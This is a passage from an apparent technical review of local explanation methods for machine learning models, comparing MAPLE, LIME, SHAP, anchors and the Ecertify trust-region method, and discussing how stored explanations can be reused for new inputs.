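Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019) extended the comparison to much larger datasets in *RL-LIM*. They measured fidelity with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match with the model and 0 for an explanation no better than always predicting the mean. On three regression datasets with four models each, MAPLE scored higher than LIME in 9 of the 12 cases. In the other three, all on a dataset of about 600,000 Facebook posts, MAPLE scored −0.17, −1.08 and −3.23.

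The worst of these scores probably reflects a few very large errors, because $R^2$ squares each error. *LIMIS*, a later version of the same paper, reports a slightly lower average absolute error for MAPLE than for LIME on that model (31.3 against 33.7). The large errors still matter to anyone who needs a reliable explanation for every input.

These experiments also included SILO, as the reviewer had asked. MAPLE had higher fidelity than SILO in 7 of the 12 regression cases. SILO had higher fidelity in 6 of the 8 cases with classifiers, mostly by tiny margins. In those eight cases, all the methods fitted small trees instead of lines. Selecting features by their root splits therefore doesn't reliably improve fidelity, though it can shorten the explanations.

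In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used models built as sums of separate parts, so that they could calculate each part's exact contribution to the output. MAPLE's explanations were further from these true contributions than LIME's in six of seven cases on real data, and SHAP's were the closest in all seven. In an earlier version of this test, from *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), MAPLE explained only 80% of the artificial models, partly because of the amount of computation it needed, while LIME explained 39%.

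This test's scoring puts slopes at a disadvantage. Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each of MAPLE's coefficients by the feature's value and compare the result with the true contribution. In the step example, the feature contributes 1 to the output at $x = 0.55$, but its slope is correctly zero, so MAPLE's contribution would count as zero. SHAP's scores are much closer to what the test measures.

### Tests on models made of steps

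Decision trees are a hard case for MAPLE's slopes because a tree's output is flat except where it jumps. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested several explainers on artificial data with known distributions. One of their measures, faithfulness, is the correlation between the features' weights and how much the output changes when each feature is replaced by values typical given the other features. The table shows the results for decision trees on two datasets that imitate real ones.

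| Simulated data | Random weights | MAPLE | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | −0.007 | 0.034 | 0.368 | 0.534 |
| Forest fires | 0.022 | 0.080 | 0.449 | 0.571 |

By this measure MAPLE was little better than random weights. It also did much worse on a decision tree than on a neural network trained on the same data, which contained steps. A neural network tends to smooth out steps, which probably leaves slopes that a local fit can detect.

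MAPLE's feature weights still correlated with the exact Shapley values on the same two decision trees, at 0.685 and 0.804, and the second correlation was slightly higher than LIME's. Liu and colleagues also found that MAPLE had the most consistent results across their five measures for a neural network trained on smooth data. The low faithfulness scores suggest that its slopes are a poor guide to what happens when one feature changes enough to cross a step. An analyst would need the weights on the training points to study that, but none of these benchmarks scored the box plots or the grid search.

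### When another feature sets the threshold

The step in the earlier example changes the output directly. A threshold can also change which other features matter, and this kind is harder for a forest to find. Yoon and colleagues built a test from 11 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 2x_2 & \text{if } x_{10} < 0,\\ x_3 + 2x_4 & \text{if } x_{10} \ge 0.\end{cases}$$

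They measured how far each method's coefficients were from the true ones. LIME failed completely, and MAPLE and SILO had difficulty, especially in finding the boundary. Yoon and colleagues attribute this difficulty to MAPLE and SILO finding neighbours from the predictions alone, since $x_{10}$ by itself carries no information about the prediction.

The average output is 0 on both sides of $x_{10} = 0$, so splitting there at the root does not reduce the variance, and DStump gives $x_{10}$ no credit. A later split can still fall on the boundary, because among points with $x_2 > 0$ the average output is about 1.6 when $x_{10}$ is negative and 0 when it isn't. But later splits are chosen using fewer points, and many leaves may still mix the two rules. A box plot along $x_{10}$ would then show a blurred boundary or none, even though every coefficient in the explanation changes at $x_{10} = 0$.

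Yoon and colleagues' own method replaces the forest with a neural network trained to select the training points that give the most accurate local fit. It recovered the coefficients much better than MAPLE did, and it had higher fidelity in all 20 of their cases on real data. However, the network is a black box, whereas an analyst can trace each of MAPLE's weights back to the splits that produced it.

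Another approach is to let the explanation's slope change. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* introduces PL-LIME, which describes each feature's effect with straight pieces anchored at the explained input. In the step example, such a fit at $x = 0.45$ could be flat on the left and rise on the right, provided that its samples reached past 0.5. This would show the reader that the output changes only if $x$ increases. PL-LIME had higher fidelity and stability than LIME on artificial and real data, but the reader still can't tell from a sloping piece whether the output climbs gradually or jumps.

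## Choosing a stored explanation for a new input

Thresholds also cause trouble when people reuse explanations, because an explanation made on one side of a threshold can be wrong on the other. Reuse saves computation and lets people learn a few explanations instead of thousands, but someone must decide which stored explanation, if any, applies to each new input. Plumb and colleagues call these stored explanations exemplar explanations, and they proposed choosing among them using MAPLE's weights on the training points. The table compares their proposal with three other rules.

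| Rule | An exemplar qualifies if | What the rule needs | If several qualify | If none qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest source | its source point is the closest | a distance measure | happens only in an exact tie | cannot happen |
| Distance cut-off | its source point is within a set radius | a distance measure and a radius | use the nearest, for example | refuse |
| Stored rule | the input meets its conditions | explanations that are rules | use the most accurate | refuse |
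| Local training distribution | the input is likely under its weights | a forest fitted to the model's outputs | report the tie | refuse |

### Matching by distance

ExplainReduce uses a version of the nearest-source rule. For a new input, it finds the closest training input and uses the proxy with the lowest error there. That training input need not be the proxy's own source, so a proxy can apply across an irregular region that extends far from its source. Seppäläinen and colleagues use Euclidean distance, admit that this has "obvious limitations", and advise users to choose a distance that suits their data.

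This rule always returns an explanation, even when it shouldn't. If a lender's training data covers only incomes from 20,000 to 80,000 dollars, an applicant who earns 2 million will still get an explanation, probably one that suits the richest people in the data.

A cut-off prevents this. In the integer program described earlier, Li, Cummings and Mintz give each explanation its own radius, and an input outside every radius gets no explanation. Separate radii make sense because a linear explanation may hold over a long distance where the model is smooth but only a very short one near a jump. The radii are hard to choose. The user can guess them or test the model to certify a region, as in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024). Either way, an ordinary distance includes features that the model ignores, so the cut-off can exclude an exemplar whose source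 matches the new input on every feature that affects the output.

### Matching by rule

Anchors need no distance measure, because anyone can check whether a new input meets their conditions.

However, rules can be too literal to match similar inputs, so exact matches are rare in text and images. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, give the example of two positive sentences, "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" and "He was really nice today and helped me a lot". The anchor for the first is the word "best", which doesn't occur in the second, although "nice" has the same role there.

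Conversely, several rules may apply to the same input and give different outputs. When Seppäläinen and colleagues used sets of if-then rules to make predictions, they followed the applicable rule with the highest measured accuracy. This always settles the conflict, but a rule that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong for this input. Telling the user that the rules conflict would be safer.

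### MAPLE's proposal

Plumb and colleagues suggest checking how likely the new input is under each exemplar's local training distribution. If it is unlikely under all of them, no exemplar should be used. If it is about equally likely under several, those exemplars may be equally applicable. This check has an advantage over distance because MAPLE's weights largely disregard features that don't affect the output.

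The MAPLE paper gives no formula for this likelihood, no cut-off for "unlikely" and no experiment on the proposal. A formula is needed because the distribution puts all its weight on training points, so any other input has a probability of zero.

One natural reading, which is not in the paper, is to count how often the new input $x$ shares a leaf with the exemplar's source point $e$. With $K$ trees, and $c_k$ equal to 1 for a shared leaf and 0 otherwise, as before, the score is

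$$s(e,x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(e,x).$$

Another reading would also divide each term by the number of training points in the leaf, as MAPLE does when it computes its weights. This can change which exemplar scores higher. Suppose $x$ shares a leaf of 5 training points with exemplar A in one of four trees, and a leaf of 100 with exemplar B in the other three. Leaf sharing alone gives A a score of 0.25 and B a score of 0.75, while dividing by leaf size gives A $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac15 = 0.05$ and B $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{3}{100} = 0.0075$. Leaf sharing alone seems better suited to choosing an explanation, since a large leaf often just means that the model's output is flat over a wide area, which is no reason to distrust an explanation there.

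### A new input next to a step

Suppose the earlier model, which outputs 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, has two exemplars with sources at 0.30 and 0.55. Their explanations are flat lines at 0 and 1, respectively. For a new input of 0.48, the model outputs 0, so the first exemplar is the right one.

The new input is 0.18 away from the first source and 0.07 away from the second, so the nearest-source rule picks the second exemplar, at 0.55, which is on the wrong side of the step. Applying the same cut-off radius to both exemplars doesn't help, because any radius large enough to include the right one also includes the wrong one. A radius of 0.05 includes neither, 0.1 includes only the wrong one, and 0.2 includes both.

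Now suppose a forest has four trees, each with a single split, at 0.47, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The splits differ slightly because each tree was trained on a different resample of the data. The first tree puts 0.48 on the same side as 0.55, and the other three put it on the same side as 0.30. Leaf sharing gives the exemplar at 0.30 a score of 0.75 and the one at 0.55 a score of 0.25, so it picks the right one.

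This depends on having training points close to the step. If the nearest ones were at 0.36 and 0.56, a tree would typically split halfway between them, at 0.46, and every tree would match 0.48 to the wrong exemplar.

Leaf sharing can also rule out exemplars that would work. If $f(x) = 10x$, a single linear explanation is correct everywhere, but the trees split this function into many small leaves, so inputs at 0.1 and 0.9 share none of them. This happens because the forest groups inputs with similar outputs, while a linear explanation stays valid wherever the slopes stay the same. The opposite error is possible in Yoon and colleagues' test function, where the sign of $x_{10}$ decides which other features matter. A forest has trouble finding that boundary, so an exemplar from one side could get a high score for an input on the other.

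### When an explanation applies, and whether it is right

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz offer a general way to score such rules for classifiers in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. They write $A(x',\pi)$ to mean that explanation $\pi$ applies to input $x'$. An anchor applies when $x'$ satisfies its conditions. A stored example could apply when it is the nearest one to $x'$, or when it lies within some distance $\tau$ of $x'$. They prefer the distance cut-off because a person can check it by looking at one example, whereas checking that an example is the nearest requires access to all the others.

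If $e(x)$ is the explanation that the system gives for $x$, and $x'$ is a random input from the data that people will actually use, the two measures are

$$\text{consistency}(x) = P\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\bigr],$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = P\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \mid A(x', e(x))\bigr].$$

Sufficiency is the relevant measure for reusing an explanation. Consistency compares only inputs that receive the same explanation, while sufficiency compares all inputs to which the explanation applies, including those the system would have explained differently. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "savannah" and the explanation is that it contains a zebra. The explanation's sufficiency is the share of all pictures with zebras that get the label "savannah", including any whose label the system would have explained by a baobab tree.

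Dasgupta and colleagues computed both for a 38-year-old farm worker in US census data, whom a model predicted to earn at most 50,000 dollars. They made two anchors for this person, with required precisions of 0.5 and 0.95.

| | Looser anchor | Stricter anchor |
|---|---|---|
| People who received this anchor as their explanation | 2,364 | 53 |
| Of these, predicted to earn at most 50,000 | 2,364 | 53 |
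| People who satisfy the anchor | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of these, predicted to earn at most 50,000 | 7,049 | 1,655 |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The sufficiency estimate leaves out the person being explained, so for the looser anchor it is $7048/7437$, or about 0.95. Both anchors have perfect consistency, but applying the looser one to everyone who satisfies it would be wrong for 389 people. The stricter anchor would be wrong for only 35, but it applies to less than a quarter as many people.

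For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision, except that Dasgupta and colleagues measure sufficiency on real inputs, while the original anchors method measures precision on altered copies of one input. Sufficiency is more useful here because the new input will be a real one.

The same calculation works for the step example. Of the ten inputs 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, six are closer to 0.55 than to 0.30, and the model outputs 1 for five of them. Under the nearest-source rule, the exemplar at 0.55 therefore has a sufficiency of 5/6. Under leaf sharing, 0.45 goes to the exemplar at 0.30 instead, and both exemplars have a sufficiency of 1.

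LIME and SHAP explanations usually come without a rule for which inputs they apply to, so their sufficiency is undefined until someone adds one. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency, but only because the scores and the base value add up to the prediction, so two inputs with identical scores must have the same output. This doesn't show whether one input's scores can be applied to another.

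As a test of matching, sufficiency checks only whether the output is the same, so an exemplar can pass even if it gives the wrong reasons. Sufficiency is also hard to estimate when explanations are very specific. Dasgupta and colleagues tried an explainer that highlights every word of a film review. Its true sufficiency is 1, but they estimated 0 because no explanation applied to a second review, and the estimator counts such cases as failures.

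The results also depend on which people the new inputs describe. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934), and SHAP with rounded scores had the highest in the other (0.885).

### Choosing the exemplar with the lowest error

A simpler approach is to choose the exemplar whose prediction is closest to the model's output. In the step example, the model outputs 0 at 0.48, the exemplar at 0.30 predicts 0 and the one at 0.55 predicts 1, so this approach correctly chooses the exemplar at 0.30. But it requires querying the model for every new input.

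Querying the model is no problem when the aim is to explain a decision it has already made, because the output is known. It is unacceptable when the exemplars are meant to replace the model, since there would be no point in consulting them after running it. It would also spoil a test of how well the exemplars predict. Seppäläinen and colleagues choose by lowest error only for training inputs.

Even when the model's output is known, a match at one input is weak evidence that an explanation fits, as the constant explanation showed earlier. For example, $g_1(x) = x$ and $g_2(x) = 1-x$ give the feature opposite effects, but both predict 0.5 at $x = 0.5$. Querying the model again at $x = 0.6$, where they predict 0.6 and 0.4, would separate them. Checking a few altered copies of the input still takes far fewer queries than making a new LIME explanation, which takes thousands.

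Applying both methods and checking whether they agree can also help. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest that a new input may be an outlier if the proxy that fits it best differs from the one used for similar inputs. In the step example, this check would flag 0.48 even though it is an ordinary input, but the flag would correctly indicate that distance is unreliable there.

### Tests on new inputs

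Few experiments test matching rules directly, and none seems to compare all four on the same inputs. The closest evidence comes from generalized infidelity, a measure that applies the explanations of neighbouring inputs to a test input and averages the errors. *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (2022) uses only the single nearest neighbour, so its version of the measure tests the nearest-source rule.

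*Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) reports this error alongside the error of each input's own explanation. The table gives mean absolute errors. MeLIME is a version of LIME that generates more realistic altered copies of the input.

| Data | Method | Own explanation | Neighbours' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | LIME | 0.015 | 0.132 |
| Iris flowers | MAPLE | 0.009 | 0.038 |
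| Medical spending | LIME | 0.158 | 0.214 |
| Medical spending | MAPLE | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Clothing images | MeLIME | 0.001 | 0.277 |
| Photographs | MeLIME | 0.100 | 0.412 |
| Film reviews | MeLIME | 0.029 | 0.391 |

Borrowed explanations were worse in every case, and far worse on images and text. Low error on the original input did not mean that an explanation would transfer well. The clothing images had the smallest error in the first column but one of the larger errors in the second. MAPLE's explanations transferred better than LIME's on both tabular datasets, perhaps because MAPLE fits its linear models to real training points, which resemble the new inputs. This is encouraging for MAPLE's explanations, but the experiment did not use MAPLE's weights to choose neighbours, so it doesn't test the proposal by Plumb and colleagues.

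Changing the explanations instead of the matching rule can also improve transfer. LINEX, the method in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, fits the explanation on two resampled versions of the neighbourhood. If a feature's effect has opposite signs in the two, LINEX sets it to zero; otherwise it keeps the smaller effect. LINEX had a lower borrowed error than MeLIME on photographs (0.279 versus 0.412) but a higher one on clothing images (0.304 versus 0.277).

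In the ExplainReduce experiments on census data, the nearest-source rule had a higher error on new inputs than a single linear model for everyone, even with the full set of local explanations available. The local explanations did better than the single model on the training data. They may have fitted their own inputs too closely, or the rule may have matched new inputs to the wrong explanations, and the results don't show which.

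Some systems combine several rules. Russo, Metta and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, store explanations of an image classifier in the form of small decision trees, which work on a compressed description of each picture. For a new picture, their system, POEM, finds the nearest stored one and reuses its tree only if three conditions hold:

- The classifier gives both pictures the same class.
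- The new picture lies inside the neighbourhood in which the tree was fitted.
- The tree sends both pictures down the same branch.

Otherwise POEM tries the next nearest picture, and if none qualifies it computes a new explanation and stores it. With 5,000 stored explanations, POEM found a match for 96% to 98% of handwritten digits, 99% of clothing images and 72% to 73% of handwritten letters. Reuse cut the average time per digit from several minutes to about 16 seconds.

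Russo and colleagues attribute the lower match rate for letters to the number of classes, since 26 classes have to share the same 5,000 explanations, or about 190 each. But POEM matched about 87% of digits with only 50 explanations per class, so letters must be harder to match for other reasons too. These rates only measure how often a stored explanation passed the checks. An explanation that passed could still be wrong, and Russo and colleagues don't compare the fidelity of reused explanations with that of new ones.

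MAnchors deals with this by refining the stored explanation for the new input. It stores short, general rules that reach a precision of only 0.8. When a new input is similar enough to a stored one, MAnchors replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest feature of the new input, for example replacing "best" with "nice". It then queries the model on altered copies of the new input and adds conditions until the rule reaches a precision of 0.95. If no stored input is similar enough, it runs the ordinary anchors search.

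Yu and colleagues tested MAnchors on a language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The average time per explanation fell from 513 to 59 seconds, and the number of altered copies by 87%. Precision was almost unchanged, as the method requires. The average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions, and its coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues attribute this loss to stored inputs that were not similar enough to the new one. A poor match therefore tends to make the rule longer and narrower in MAnchors, whereas under the nearest-source rule it can produce a wrong explanation that goes unnoticed.

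## Measuring the region in which an explanation holds

One can query the model around an example to measure how far the example's explanation stays accurate, instead of guessing the radius for a distance cut-off. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, by Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, introduces a method for this called Ecertify. It only needs to query the model, and it works with any explanation that can make predictions for other inputs.

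### The largest cube

Let $g_x$ be the explanation of an example $x$. Its fidelity at another input $x'$ is

$$h(x') = 1 - |f(x') - g_x(x')|.$$

The user sets a minimum fidelity $\theta$. The main experiments use 0.75, which allows an error of up to 0.25. Ecertify then looks for the largest half-width $w$ such that

$$h(x') \ge \theta \quad \text{whenever} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le w \text{ for every feature } i.$$

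These inputs form a cube around $x$, with as many dimensions as there are features. This cube is the explanation's trust region.

In the earlier example with a step at 0.5, the trust region has a half-width of 0.20 around the exemplar at 0.30 but only 0.05 around the exemplar at 0.55. The new input at 0.48 therefore falls inside the correct exemplar's region and outside the wrong one's, which would be impossible if both regions had the same radius.

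The cube has to be symmetric, so it leaves out some inputs for which the explanation is correct. The region around 0.30 ends at 0.10, although the explanation is also correct for all lower values. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that their approach could also search for boxes with unequal sides.

### The search and the three sampling strategies

Ecertify first checks the example itself and stops if the fidelity there is below $\theta$. Otherwise it tests a series of cubes, ten in the experiments. If a cube passes, the next one is twice as wide, or halfway to the upper limit if that is smaller. If a cube fails, the input that violated the threshold sets a new upper limit, and the next cube has a width halfway between that limit and the largest cube that has passed. Ecertify queries only the shell between the largest passed cube and the new one, because earlier rounds have already tested the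 inside.

For the exemplar at 0.30, a search that starts with a half-width of 0.08 might go as follows.

| Round | Half-width tested | Result | Largest passed | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | pass | 0.08 | none |
| 2 | 0.16 | pass | 0.16 | none |
| 3 | 0.32 | violation at 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.21 | violation at 0.505 | 0.16 | 0.205 |
| 5 | 0.183 | pass | 0.183 | 0.205 |
| 6 | 0.194 | pass | 0.194 | 0.205 |

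With several features, the violating input differs from the example by a different amount in each. Ecertify cautiously sets the limit to the smallest of these differences that exceeds the half-width already passed. If the differences are 0.3 and 0.9 and no cube has passed yet, the limit becomes 0.3, although a cube of half-width 0.8 would also exclude that input.

There are three strategies for spending the $Q$ queries allowed per cube:

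- **Uniform** sampling queries $Q$ random points in the shell.
- **Uniform incremental** sampling queries clusters of points around random centres. With $Q = 1{,}000$ it has about 100 queries per round, so it tries 50 points around each of 2 centres, then 25 around each of 4 new centres, then 12 around each of 8, and so on.
- **Adaptive incremental** sampling also starts from random centres but concentrates on the ones with the lowest fidelity nearby. From 16 centres with 1 query each, it keeps the worst 8 and makes 3 queries around each, then 6 around each of the worst 4, and 12 around each of the worst 2.

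Dhurandhar and colleagues recommend uniform sampling for up to about 100 features, the incremental version for around 1,000 and the adaptive one for around 10,000. All three were much faster than a general-purpose optimiser they adapted for comparison. With 10,000 features and 10,000 queries per cube, the three methods took 5 to 113 seconds, while the optimiser took 73 minutes.

### What a pass guarantees

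Suppose a share $F$ of the shell violates the threshold. A random query misses the violations with probability $1-F$, and $1 - F \le e^{-F}$, so

$$P(\text{all } Q \text{ queries miss}) = (1-F)^Q \le e^{-QF}.$$

If $F$ is 1%, the bound is about 0.37 for 100 queries and 0.00005 for 1,000. But if only 0.01% of the shell violates the threshold, 1,000 queries will miss it about 90% of the time. Passing the test therefore shows that violations are probably rare, but some may still exist. After 300 uniform queries without a violation, we can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the shell violates the threshold.

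The paper's theorem uses the same argument with a margin $\varepsilon$. $F$ is the share of inputs whose fidelity is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the cube. If the lowest fidelity is at least $\varepsilon$ below $\theta$, all these inputs violate the threshold, and the formula limits the chance of certifying the cube by mistake. For the two incremental strategies, $F$ is measured around the best centre, so it can be much larger if a centre lands near the worst input.

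### Why the regions shrink as features are added

In the synthetic test, the correct half-width of the cube is known. Near the example, which is at the origin, the model adds up its $d$ features, and the explanation gives each a weight of 0.75 instead of 1. The error is a quarter of the sum's absolute value, so it stays within 0.25 when the sum is between −1 and 1. The sum is largest at a corner of the cube, where it equals $dw$ for a cube of half-width $w$, so the correct half-width is $1/d$, or 0.1 for 10 features and 0.0001 for 10,000. With 10,000 queries per cube, all three strategies came close to these values.

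This success is surprising, because random queries rarely land near a corner. With 10 features and a cube twice as wide as it should be, about 0.5% of the inputs in the cube violate the threshold. A hundred uniform queries would find no violation about 61% of the time, and a thousand would find none less than 1% of the time. With 100 features, the sum over a random input in a cube twice too wide has a standard deviation of about 0.12. A violation requires a sum beyond 1, more than eight standard deviations from the mean, so no realistic number of random queries would find one.

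The search probably got the right answer because its upper limit is conservative. If it starts with a half-width of 1, the first cube fails almost immediately. The smallest of 100 random differences in that cube averages 1/101, so the limit happens to be near 0.01, and the search cannot go above it. A check by Dhurandhar and colleagues supports this explanation. When they used the largest or the average difference instead of the smallest, the search overestimated the half-width in high dimensions.

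Their two estimates of the guarantee, the chance that the lowest fidelity found is within 0.01 of the true minimum, also disagree. For uniform sampling with 10,000 features and 10,000 queries, one method estimates this chance at essentially 1, while another, based on extreme value statistics, gives a lower bound of only 0.07. The calculation for 100 features suggests that the first figure is far too optimistic.

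### A radius that needs no queries

If the model cannot change too fast, part of the region comes for free. A model is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Suppose the explanation is linear with weights $\alpha$ and matches the model at $x$. Between $x$ and $x'$, the model's output changes by at most $L\lVert x'-x\rVert$ and the explanation's by at most $\lVert\alpha\rVert\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so

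$$|f(x') - g_x(x')| \le (L + \lVert\alpha\rVert)\,\lVert x'-x\rVert.$$

The error therefore stays within a tolerance $\tau$ up to a distance of

$$r = \frac{\tau}{L + \lVert\alpha\rVert}.$$

In the synthetic test with one feature, the tolerance is 0.25, the explanation norm is 0.75 and the Lipschitz constant is 1, so the formula gives a radius of $0.25/1.75$, or about 0.14. This is a seventh of the true half-width, which is 1, because the formula does not account for the model and the explanation sloping the same way.

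This region has no chance of error, unlike a sampled one, and Ecertify can use it as a starting point. But the user must know $L$, and a model whose output jumps has no such constant. The method therefore can't be used on the step example or on ordinary tree ensembles, including the credit model in the next experiment.

### Reusing explanations on credit data

HELOC is a home equity credit dataset with 23 features and fewer than 7,000 training examples. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained boosted trees on it. They then explained a randomly chosen example with LIME, measured the explanation's trust region, and removed every example the region covered, repeating these steps until no examples were left. This took at most about one explanation for every ten examples and saved about 80% of the queries.

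The saving depends on the assumption that each LIME explanation takes 5,000 queries, the software's default. In the paper's experiments on tabular data, LIME used 1,000. Measuring a region can take up to 10,000 more queries, in ten rounds of 1,000. If every region took all 10,000, a saving of 80% would mean that about one example in 15 needed its own explanation. If each explanation took 1,000 queries instead, explaining one example in 15 would save only about 27%.

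A bigger problem is the definition of coverage. An example counted as covered if the 60% of its features that LIME ranked highest fell inside the region. The other features, about nine of the 23, could have any value. When 80% of the features had to fall inside, the regions covered almost no other examples. This is expected in a space with many dimensions. Even if each feature had an independent 80% chance of falling within range, all 23 would do so only 0.6% of the time.

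The guarantee for the cube therefore doesn't apply to most of the reused explanations. In a direct check, their average fidelity was above 0.75, which is useful evidence for this dataset. Anyone who relaxes the definition of coverage on another dataset would have to repeat the check. The experiment also left out examples where LIME's own explanation had a fidelity below 0.75.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested whether inputs inside a region would get similar explanations if explained separately. For 22 certified examples, the five most important features overlapped by 85% on average with those of inputs inside the region and by 77% with those of random inputs outside it. The rank correlations were 0.74 inside and 0.61 outside. The differences are statistically clear but modest. Inputs inside the region shared about 4.3 of the top five features with the example, and inputs outside shared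 about 3.9.

### Comparing LIME and SHAP by the size of their regions

LIME's regions were typically wider than SHAP's, even though SHAP usually matches the model exactly at the example and LIME often doesn't. (SHAP scores were converted into an equivalent linear model so that they could be applied to other inputs.) For one HELOC example, LIME's fidelity at the example itself was 0.87, which was enough for a region at $\theta = 0.75$ but would not have been at 0.9. For another, it was below 0.75, so LIME had no region, while SHAP still had one. Which method has the wider region thus depends on how much error the user accepts.

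A wide region doesn't prove that an explanation is good either, because even the constant explanation has a wide region where the model's output barely changes. In the synthetic test, the constant explanation's half-width is $0.25/d$, a quarter of the linear explanation's. Reporting the constant explanation's region as a baseline would show how much of the width is due to the feature weights.

The results for photographs, which came from ImageNet, are less informative. The half-widths were around 0.00001 for LIME and mostly smaller for SHAP. One divided by the number of pixels is 0.00002, so the cautious upper limit may have determined these widths too. LIME also used only 10 altered copies per explanation, to save time. One step of brightness in an ordinary image file is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so no other photograph could fall inside regions this small.

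### Later work on certifying explanations

Formal verification avoids sampling error by proving that a property holds throughout a region, but it needs access to the network's internals and a lot of computation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) made earlier algorithms up to ten times faster on small networks, but its method still took about an hour per image on networks with tens of millions of parameters.

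Verified regions can also have freer shapes than boxes, which are made from a separate interval for each feature. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) uses a logical solver to find such regions. In two-dimensional views, they covered larger areas than the boxes, which sometimes shrank to a line or a single point.

Other researchers accept a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) replaces all-or-nothing stability with a "soft" version that sampling can estimate for any model and any attribution method. Sampling suits this goal better than Ecertify's, because random queries can estimate how common violations are much more easily than they can rule them out.

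Koriche and colleagues bound an average error instead of the worst one. They describe each input by $d$ yes-or-no features and make altered copies $z$ in which each feature keeps its value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$. Their explanation uses at most $k$ features and matches the model at $x$. They want to know how much the model's output differs from $f(x)$ among the copies for which the explanation still predicts $f(x)$. These include every copy that keeps all $k$ features, so they make up at least a share $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$ of the total. The average squared error among them can therefore be at most

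$$(1+e^{-\sigma})^{k}$$

times the average over all copies. With five features and $\sigma = 3$, so that each feature changes in about 5% of copies, the factor is 1.28. A low average error near the example thus carries over to the inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent to it, although individual inputs can still be far off.

Some newer work certifies that an explanation stays the same, rather than that its predictions stay accurate. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls SHAP values locally stable in a region if the score of each feature $j$ stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon_j$ of its value at the example. Local accuracy then implies that the model's output can change by at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_d$ in the region. This condition is much stricter than Ecertify's. For $f(x) = 10x$, a linear explanation holds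 everywhere, but the SHAP score changes by 1 whenever $x$ changes by 0.1.

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify the attribution of each pixel in an image separately. They think a single number for the whole image, as in Ecertify, is too coarse because a few unstable pixels can affect it disproportionately.

People who run a model also have to decide when a certificate is no longer valid. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) reuses a stored explanation only if the new input is similar to the original, the model gives both the same prediction, the model hasn't changed since (or someone has confirmed that the explanation is still valid), and the explanation is accurate enough on the new input. Ecertify's regions also need the check for model changes, because retraining the model can invalidate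 all of them at once.

A change in the data can make explanations unfaithful even when the model stays the same. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases where this happens while the model's predictions still meet their certified standard. It proposes certifying predictions and explanations together, using statistical bounds on the faithfulness and instability of the explanations under different operating conditions.

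## What theory guarantees about explanations on unseen inputs

Ecertify checks one explanation by querying the model around its source point. Theorists have also asked what can be proved about explanations in general from a sample of real inputs, including how well they will perform on untested inputs. Li and colleagues call this explanation generalisation.

The problem mainly affects methods such as MAPLE, which fit all their explanations to one sample of real data. LIME can make as many altered copies of an input as it needs, so it can fit the chosen neighbourhood as closely as a linear model allows. MAPLE can't make more real data, so if only a few training points lie near an input, its explanation may fit those points well and new ones badly, just as a model can overfit its training set.

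### Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity

Neighbourhood fidelity starts from a real source point and tests its explanation on targets drawn around it, which may be unrealistic. Li and colleagues reverse the order. They draw a real target $x$ from the data distribution $D$, then draw a source $x'$ near it, and check how well the explanation made for $x'$ predicts the model's output at $x$:

$$\mathrm{MNF}(f,g) = E_{x\sim D}\,E_{x'\sim N_x}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x)-g_{x'}(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

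This is mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, which is also a measure of error.

Using real targets matters because models can behave erratically on inputs unlike any in the data. Suppose there are two features, the second is always 0 in real data, and the model is $f = x_1 - 3x_1x_2^2$. For every real input, the output is $x_1$. A linear explanation fitted at the origin over a normal neighbourhood with a standard deviation of 1 gives $x_1$ a weight of $1-3=-2$, because the average of $x_2^2$ is 1 in that neighbourhood. This weight has the wrong sign for all real inputs. An explanation fitted to real targets gives the correct weight of 1.

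The mirrored measure also has weaknesses. If a third feature always equals $x_1$ in the data, then $x_1$, $x_3$ and $-x_1+2x_3$ all have zero error, so you can't tell from a low error which feature the model uses. Li and colleagues also warn about rare cases, such as patients with an unusual disease. Most of the real targets near such a patient may be patients who are more typical, in which case the explanation will mainly describe how the model treats those patients.

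### A bound on the error for new inputs

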